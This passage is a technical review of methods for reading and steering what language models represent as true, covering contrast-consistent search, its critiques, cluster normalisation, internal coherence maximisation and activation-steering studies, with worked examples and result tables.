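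Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a rule of logic instead of labels. A clear yes–no question has exactly one correct answer. If a model's activations represent whether each answer is correct, those representations should follow the same rule, and a researcher can search the activations for a feature that does. By this definition, a model knows the answer to a question if a simple probe, found without labels, gives "yes" and "no" opposite and confident scores. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to pass this test.

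### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each, φ⁺ for "Yes" and φ⁻ for "No", without recording which text is true.

The two activations differ in two main ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researcher averages the activations of all the Yes texts and subtracts this average from each of them, then does the same for the No texts:

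φ̃⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺  and  φ̃⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

Suppose one number in the activation goes up by 5 if the text ends in "Yes", and goes up by 1 if the text is true and down by 1 if it is false. It will be 6 or 4 for the Yes texts and 1 or −1 for the No texts. If "Yes" is right half the time, the averages are 5 and 0, and subtracting each group's average from its texts leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

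A linear probe of the same form as a logistic regression then turns each normalised activation into a score between 0 and 1. Call the two scores p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second, confidence, is small when at least one score is near 0. A useless probe can minimize either term alone. One that always outputs 0.5 makes the consistency term zero, and one that always outputs 0 makes the confidence term zero.

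| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |

To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the first row, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the probe answers Yes.

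The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so CCS can sort the questions into two groups but cannot identify which group has the answer Yes. Burns and colleagues used the test labels for this one choice, trying both assignments and reporting the more accurate one. They also describe a way to make this choice without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that the joint statement falls in must be the false one, provided that the model can handle such combinations.

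Because of this choice, even a useless probe scores at least 50%, and many score higher. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reports that random directions averaged 64% accuracy on contrast pairs from five datasets, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for supervised probes.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, in which the model answers without seeing worked examples. To make this baseline stronger, they moved its cut-off so that the model gave each answer half of the time, much like the median cut-off that repaired Qwen3-0.6B's answers about logic. The table leaves out a sixth model, T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

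| Model | Zero-shot, with moved cut-off | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| **Average** | **67.2%** | **71.2%** | **83.7%** |

The average gain was 4 points, but most of it came from T5, and the average gain across the other four models was less than 2 points. CCS was also less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points instead of 6.1. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so CCS was not just learning which answer was more common in one dataset.

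The most relevant test for latent knowledge used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate these answers while still representing the right ones. Most models' answers hardly changed, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

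This result depends on which part of the model's activations CCS uses. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text. When CCS used activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's answers did.

The prompts also may not have misled the model in the intended sense. Burns and colleagues found that a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have disrupted the output whether or not it was false. With the absurd answers, the model's most probable next words were mostly irrelevant to the question, and many were numbers. The experiment therefore shows that CCS can work when a model's output is confused, but not that it can find the truth when a model deliberately says something else. Burns and colleagues left that question to later work.

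### Why a low loss is no evidence of truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved two theorems about the loss. The first starts with any yes–no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe that gives the Yes text a score of h and the No text a score of 1 − h:

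consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence term = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The probe has the lowest possible loss, but its answers only report whether the number of letters is even.

The second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. Any probe can be changed to give any list of answers, right or wrong. Its scores stay the same wherever it already gives the listed answer, and everywhere else each score p becomes 1 − p, which reverses the answer. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term stays at 0.01.

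The original confidence term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a symmetrical version, which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The smallest of the four is 0.1 both before and after the change, so the loss stays at 0.02. The new probe has the same loss as the old one and gives exactly the listed answers.

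Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ would have the same effect without any correction to the loss, as the first and last rows of the earlier table show. Under the loss, the choice between Yes and No is a separate decision for every question, but Burns and colleagues treated it as one decision for the whole dataset.

The theorems prove that wrong solutions exist, but not that CCS finds them. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, and none of these may track the number of letters in new questions. Training is also more likely to produce some solutions than others, depending on the prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure. Truth could still be the feature that CCS usually finds, but only experiments can show whether it is, because neither a low loss nor the argument that truth is consistent is enough.

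### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments on T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions), and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained each CCS probe 50 times from different random starting weights. They also applied principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding structure in data, to the differences between paired activations.

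In the first experiment, the methods had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the unmodified reviews well, but the extra words reduced their accuracy to about 50%. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. The words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, and on a dataset about topics, PCA and k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla.

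No real dataset looks like this, so the second experiment inserted an opinion into the prompt. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times to produce a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer, rather than a representation of anyone's opinion.

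The third experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the test question. The task was to choose the topic of a text. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice, who opposed capitalism, always gave the wrong answer when the text was about a company and the correct answer otherwise. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies too, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect.

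The fourth experiment changed only the instructions. On *TruthfulQA*, the probes for Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Presenting these as instructions given to a Professor Smith had a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge.

In later work on another dataset of common misconceptions, *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) found that CCS on Mistral-7B scored 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with the professor. A supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts, so the truth was equally easy to read from the activations each time. These results count against the explanation that the instructions changed what the model worked out about each question,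 which one might suspect because Burns and colleagues had warned that CCS needs a model that actively evaluates whether the text is true.

### Why the probes find the most prominent feature

PCA helps explain these results. Applied to contrast pairs, it takes the difference φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻ for each question, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and answers according to which side of zero each difference falls on along that direction. It doesn't require probabilities to add up to 1, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy in Burns and colleagues' tests, compared with 71.2% for CCS. In Fry and colleagues' tests, it scored 73% and CCS scored 71%. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would.

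CCS resembles PCA partly because its answers also depend only on the difference between the two activations. It answers Yes if p⁺ is greater than p⁻, which happens exactly when the weighted sum of φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻ is above zero. The size of the scores is a poor guide to accuracy. Fry and colleagues compared probes on UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder using BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions. The encoder probe's scores looked much more confident, but it was right only 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe.

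Laurito and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the resemblance. Let X and Y be the positions of φ̃⁺ and φ̃⁻ along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance that PCA maximises is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. If X and Y are always 2 and −2, in either order, the variance is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. If they are always equal, it is 0. A direction along which paired activations differ strongly therefore does well by both methods, whatever it represents. Such a direction is a salient feature, and CCS finds the truth only if truth is the most salient feature left after normalisation.

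Laurito and colleagues suggest that "Banana" may be salient in this sense because the model represents combinations of features, such as "ends in 'positive' and then 'Banana'". The word's effect then need not cancel out when the probe compares the two texts of a pair, even though the word appears in both. Suppose that along some direction, the difference between the two activations is 3 for banana prompts and 1 for shed prompts. Normalisation subtracts the average difference, 2, which leaves 1 for every banana prompt and −1 for every shed prompt. The standard normalisation therefore separates the prompts cleanly into two groups that are unrelated to the review.

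### Normalising each group separately

This explanation suggests a remedy. Subtracting 3 from the banana prompts and 1 from the shed prompts would remove the split. But it is difficult to find the groups without knowing about the bananas in advance, and to remove the split without also removing the information about truth.

Laurito and colleagues' method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair. Truth should largely cancel out of the average because every pair contains one true and one false text, but shared features such as "Banana" remain. A clustering algorithm then groups the averages, and the researcher normalises each group separately before training the probe. The table shows accuracies for Mistral-7B on film reviews.

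| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Supervised probe | 94% | 85% |

The method recovered much of the lost accuracy, except for PCA with Alice's opinion. It made no real difference to the effect of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues had not expected it to, because that case had no separate distracting feature to remove.

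They also found weaker distraction effects than Farquhar and colleagues had. In Mistral-7B, most CCS probes failed when the prompt contained Alice's opinion, but only a few predicted her opinion instead. On three models, the researchers could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice opposes capitalism. Distractions can make CCS fail, but the effect varies between models.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that better consistency rules would solve the general problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth, so a stricter rule could exclude arbitrary features such as the word "banana" but still leave many candidates. Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns the more hopeful view that there might be few such candidates, in which case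 a researcher could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) uses a richer kind of consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels for a whole dataset such that the model can predict each label from the others. The method uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations. It gives every set of labels a score:

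U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model assigns each of four labels a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the sum of the logarithms is about −0.4, compared with about −2.0 if each probability is 0.6. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct.

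Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: "lying is more harmless than honesty", its reverse, and a similar pair comparing cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Four sets of labels avoid contradictions. Two of them favour honesty in one comparison and dishonesty in the other, which makes the labels harder to predict from each other. Of the remaining two, the model assigns a higher probability to the set that favours honesty and correct code, given what it has learned about the word "harmless". The model already associates the words "True" and "False" with particular answers, so ICM has no sign ambiguity to resolve.

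Checking every possible set of labels would take too long. The algorithm starts from about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and computes the new score. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if it falls, though it accepts lower scores less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

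| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on human or correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers on *TruthfulQA* | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths problems and the 70-billion-parameter version for the rest. The comparison with CCS is uneven, because ICM fine-tunes the whole model whereas CCS trains only a linear probe. The blog task is interesting because human annotators scored only 60% on it. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

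ICM can only find concepts that the model already has and that fit the task description. In one test, the researchers asked the model to pick the better of two poems but secretly defined "better" as mentioning the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why coherence can improve accuracy. A few labels are compatible with many ways of answering new questions, and a large model could fit any of them. Preferring answers that are coherent according to the pretrained model narrows the choice, and the pretrained model is the best available guide because it approximates the process that produced its training data. This only partly supports using coherence to find latent knowledge, because the training data consist of what people wrote, and the argument gives no reason to expect coherence to correct a mistake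 that most writers share.

*TruthfulQA* should be a good test of this, since its false answers are popular misconceptions, and ICM scored 90.9% on it. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that the correct labels may have leaked into the consistency check. According to them, the check grouped answers to the same question if they had the same correct label. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its national government, and one group contains only wrong answers. The grouping revealed that these answers were either all true or all false. They named different cities, so they could not all be true and had to be false.

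Shrivastava and colleagues also came close to ICM's results with much simpler methods. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning a model on its own zero-shot answers, after removing contradictions, worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. On Alpaca, a single worked example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with several correctly labeled examples. This suggests that much of the original gap arose because the model did not understand the task format. They also ran ICM on Alpaca, using settings they had confirmed with Wen and colleagues. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a researcher without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

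### Salient distractions, lopsided data and unanswerable questions

Standard tests are unusually favourable to all these methods because truth is often the most salient feature in the data, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time and tested several prompting and probing methods on Llama 3.1. These included bootstrapping, which feeds a model's answers back to it as worked examples, but not ICM, a related method that needs more compute.

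To test the effect of salient features, they asked models to compare a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense changed most by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help CCS or PCA when the prompt mentioned the professor's opinion, although it had helped with Alice's opinion in Laurito and colleagues' tests.

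The methods also failed in a more realistic test, on political statements. Each statement had a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, the answers matched political leaning better than correctness for every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine the outputs of many directions. Someone using the other methods to find claims that a model represented as false could have gotten a list of claims from one side of politics instead.

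Unbalanced training data should make CCS less accurate because of how it normalises activations. In the earlier example with the numbers 6, 4, 1 and −1, suppose that "Yes" is right for every training question. Every Yes text then has the value 6 and every No text −1. Subtracting each group's average leaves 0 everywhere, which removes the information about truth along with the information about the answer word. CCS and PCA did get significantly worse when all the maths solutions in the training data were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, since normalisation should remove the information about truth in that case too.

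The same problem arises in a practical task, detecting rare malicious behaviour. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, and some sequences downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75.

For unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured this with

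relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

which is 100% if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none that did without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. The measure also falls when the two kinds of question get different average scores, as happened with CCS, so a low figure does not always mean that the method was equally confident about both. Either way, a user could not have relied on the scores to tell which questions the model could answer.

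### Training on questions that people can check

Easy-to-hard generalisation is a compromise between using labels and not using them. The researcher trains a probe or a model on easy questions, which people can label reliably, and hopes that it will also work on hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements that one number is larger than another, then applied it to the computer commands. With the 70-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.87, the best result for lopsided data, because the probe was not trained on the lopsided examples. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached with balanced data.

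Evidence on the approach as a whole is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data, but it also cites work in which hard data gave better results. It notes that many of these studies divided questions only coarsely into easy and hard.

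Canavan and colleagues tried combining the two approaches. Labels on easy questions could keep the probe from picking up distractions such as political leaning, while consistency on the hard questions could keep it relevant to those questions. In one version, they trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the labelled easy questions. In another, they combined up to 256 probes and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy questions. These methods sometimes beat the others, but none was reliable across all three challenges.

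Anyone who uses such a method on questions beyond human ability also cannot check directly whether it worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers cannot directly measure generalisation to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. Researchers can imitate the situation by hiding labels they have, as Canavan and colleagues did. But these tests use questions that people can answer correctly, so, as in ARC's report, researchers cannot use them to distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from a human simulator.

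## Knowledge as what the model uses: steering and other interventions

Probes and consistency searches can find an answer in a model's activations, but they cannot show whether that answer influences what the model writes. Engine noise can indicate how fast a car is going, but muffling the engine would not slow the car. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that information read from activations may likewise be a by-product that does not affect the output.

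The model may also use the information for something other than its answer. For example, the truth direction that Ravfogel and colleagues traced to the prediction of later text might help a model predict a correction after a falsehood, while other information determines whether it answers Yes or No.

A stricter definition counts information as knowledge only if the model uses it. By this definition, a model knows whether a statement is true if changing the internal state that carries this information changes the model's answers to match. Researchers test this by editing activations while the model runs.

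### Adding, removing and swapping

Let h be the activation of one token at one layer, and v a direction of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of v:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets how much of v is added. If h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the new activation is (5, 4). If v is a truth direction, adding it should make the model treat the text as true, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

A researcher can also remove whatever the activation contains along v:

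h′ = h − (v·h)v

In the example, v·h is 3, so the result is (0, 4). If the model's answers change, the direction contributed to them. If they stay the same, the model may have another copy of the information. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction for a language reliably changed the language of models' output, but that removing it did not completely erase that language from their output. So adding a direction can be enough to change an output even if the model can produce that output without it.

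Swapping, also called activation patching, uses two runs of the model:

h(i, ℓ) in run B ← h(i, ℓ) from run A

To swap activations, a researcher saves the activation of token i at layer ℓ while the model reads text A, then inserts it at the same token and layer while the model reads text B. Marks and Tegmark used this method to find where LLaMA-2-13B stores the truth of a statement. Swapping doesn't require the researcher to know which direction represents truth, but it copies everything in the activation, not only the information about truth.

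### Why the best probe may steer badly

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is on average 1 higher for true statements than for false ones. The second has the same average for both, so the class means differ by Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The second number might measure how familiar the wording is, and familiar wording also raises the first number.

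The best linear classifier takes this correlation into account. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within each class, the classifier points along

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

The first column of Σ⁻¹ is (1, −0.8)/0.36, so w points along (1, −0.8). This classifier scores a statement by subtracting 0.8 times the familiarity from the first number, which cancels much of the variation unrelated to truth.

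| Direction | Gap between classes | Spread within a class | AUROC | Effect of a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | First number +1, second unchanged |
| (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.88 | First number +0.78, second −0.62 |

The order reverses for steering. If only the first number influences the answer, a push along the classifier's direction has 78% of the effect of a push along (1, 0). The classifier's push also lowers the second number, so later layers receive the activation that a true statement in unusually unfamiliar wording would produce, which may disturb the model in other ways.

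The example also shows why a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model represents as true. The second number has a weight of −0.8, but on its own it can't separate true statements from false ones at all.

### The first truth-steering experiments

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to close the gap between what probes find and what models say. They worked with LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and two versions of it trained to follow instructions, Alpaca and Vicuna. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads. The researchers trained a probe on every head using answers to *TruthfulQA* questions, selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and changed the output a of each one:

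a′ = a + ασθ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of its output along θ. The push is the same for every question and every token of the answer.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score zero. The intervention raised it from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. For LLaMA-7B, the researchers compared several directions, each at its best strength:

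| Direction added | Truthful × informative | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 26.2% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 27.0% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 28.8% |

Among the interventions, the difference in means worked best, as in the two-dimensional example. But a prompt with worked examples scored higher, 49.5% to the intervention's 43.5%, when both could use only 5% of the questions. Combining them gave 51.4%.

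Marks and Tegmark tested steering on a topic that had played no part in finding the direction. They gave LLaMA-2 models statements about the meaning of Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and compared the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of false statements, and measured

effect = (D after steering − D before) / (D for true statements − D before)

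where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the first figure to 0.45. The effect is then 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model treats false statements as if they were true. They also subtracted the direction from true statements and measured the opposite effect.

The directions came from statements about cities and their negations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.52 for the logistic regression direction. Both directions classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy, so accuracy did not predict how much a direction would change the answers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, logistic regression caught up on true statements but not on false ones.

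One of their baselines, a direction for probable text, complicates the result. It had been unreliable as a truth probe, but it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. True statements about Spanish words are nearly always more probable than false ones, so a push towards "probable" could produce the same answers as a push towards "true". Successful steering therefore shows that a direction affects the answer, but not what the direction represents.

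### Accurate probes with weak or reversed effects

To measure the difference between reading and steering more finely, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between the best classifier and the difference in means:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

The formula corrects less for correlated variation as λ increases. In the two-dimensional example, it gives (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)), which is (1, −0.8) at λ = 0, (1, −0.4) at λ = 1, and approaches (1, 0) as λ grows further.

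They applied the series to three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using *TruthfulQA* answers for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. A strong push along any direction can change an answer by disrupting the model, so they compared directions at strengths that had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated sentences.

Reading worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance within a class, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best when λ was at least ten times larger. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the margin between true and false answers 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute this exception largely to differences between the texts they used for reading and for steering. Across ten layers, three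 models and both concepts, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference in means as the best direction for reading in 59 of 60 cases.

Even the difference in means can steer the wrong way. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) examined individual attention heads in three models for five concepts, including truthfulness and wealth-seeking. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding it made the model choose them less often. They searched for such cases, so their examples don't show how common the reversal is. But when they flipped the signs of vectors whose effect on later heads suggested they were reversed, inference-time intervention improved in 27 of 30 experiments.

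Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single truth direction using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a sum of features, here drawn from a dictionary of 16,384. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions incorrectly, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly small changes in them affected the margin between True and False. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

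Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed about 6% of the answers. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 12%, even though this moved the probe's score less than a third as much. Removing 16 random features changed about 1%. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18%, so the probe had found something that affected the answers, but the features most aligned with the probe were mostly not responsible.

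A failure to change the answer is weaker evidence than a success. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction that separated true from false perfectly, but small pushes along it had no orderly effect on how often the model told the truth. Without a push, the model never told the truth in that condition, so a push could have moved it closer to a truthful answer without producing one. Pushing at a different layer might also have given a different result.

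### Using internal information to correct answers

Instead of adding the same vector to every question, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, calculated a separate edit for each one. They trained a "knowledge" probe to predict the correct option and a "prediction" probe to predict the option the model would choose. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the activation that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe:

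h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

Here W contains the weights of the prediction probe, p its scores for the options, and k the scores of the knowledge probe. If p is (3, 1, 0) and k is (0, 2, 1), the prediction probe's scores on the edited activation are (0, 2, 1), so it predicts that the model will now choose the second option instead of the first. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with edits at six layers:

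| Test | Original model | Edited model | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthfulQA* | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age: questions that invite age stereotypes | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K: school maths problems | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| BBH: algorithmic puzzles | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% |

The same edit helped Qwen 2.5 7B less, raising its *TruthfulQA* score from 58.8% to 64.1%, although the knowledge probe reached 80.1%. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the probe scored at most 0.2 points higher than either model, so there was almost nothing to correct.

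Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from a mismatch between what a model encodes and what it predicts. But the gap was largest on tests with conventions that a probe can learn from labels. On BBQ, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38–51% of the time. The researchers suggest that Llama may have recognised that these questions had no definite answer and guessed anyway, but the probes may also have learned how often "undetermined" is correct.

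On the maths problems, letting Qwen answer in free text improved accuracy more than any edit did. Qwen chose the correct option 47.8% of the time, and the edit raised this to at most 49.6%. In free text, it was right 91.6% of the time, probably because it could work through the problem in writing. With free-text answers, KAPPA slightly lowered accuracy on maths but raised it from 41.7% to 44.2% on *TruthfulQA*.

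In a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from editing. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom were in danger. The model flagged 45% of the dangerous cases in its replies, while a probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour.

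That figure overstates the gap. It is an AUROC minus the share of dangers detected, and these measure different things. The program that graded the replies also missed warnings in unexpected wording, and a better grading program raised the detection rate to 72.9%. Doctors had written 132 of the dangerous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A probe that only recognised whether a doctor or a patient had written the text would therefore have an AUROC of 0.83.

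The most successful edit added a vector pointing from the average activation of missed dangers to that of detected ones. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses but lost 4 of the 65 detections. Setting 20 features from a sparse autoencoder to values typical of detected dangers changed no results. In a second model, Steerling-8B, activating or suppressing medical concepts related to danger worked no better than doing the same with random concepts.

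### When steering produces the right answer

An edit that corrects a model's wrong answers does not by itself show that the model knew the right ones, because accuracy can rise for simpler reasons. For example, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, corrected many of Qwen3-0.6B's answers about logic just by moving the cut-off for YES. A steering vector that lowered the logit of YES by the same amount would have had the same effect, using only information that was already in the output probabilities.

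| Rival explanation | Control | Studies with a version of this control |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance changes some answers | Apply a random edit of comparable size | Li and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker, Tiwari and colleagues, Basu and colleagues |
| The edit makes the model more cautious | Count evasive answers separately from correct ones | Li and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker |
| The edit favours one answer word | Move the cut-off instead, or change the answer words | Villuri and colleagues (cut-off), Park and colleagues (answer labels) |
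| The edit favours a style of answer | Test on questions where right and wrong answers have the same style | Li and colleagues, in part |
| The edit carries the answer | Use a fixed vector from another topic, or repeat the edit with arbitrary labels | Marks and Tegmark (other topic) |

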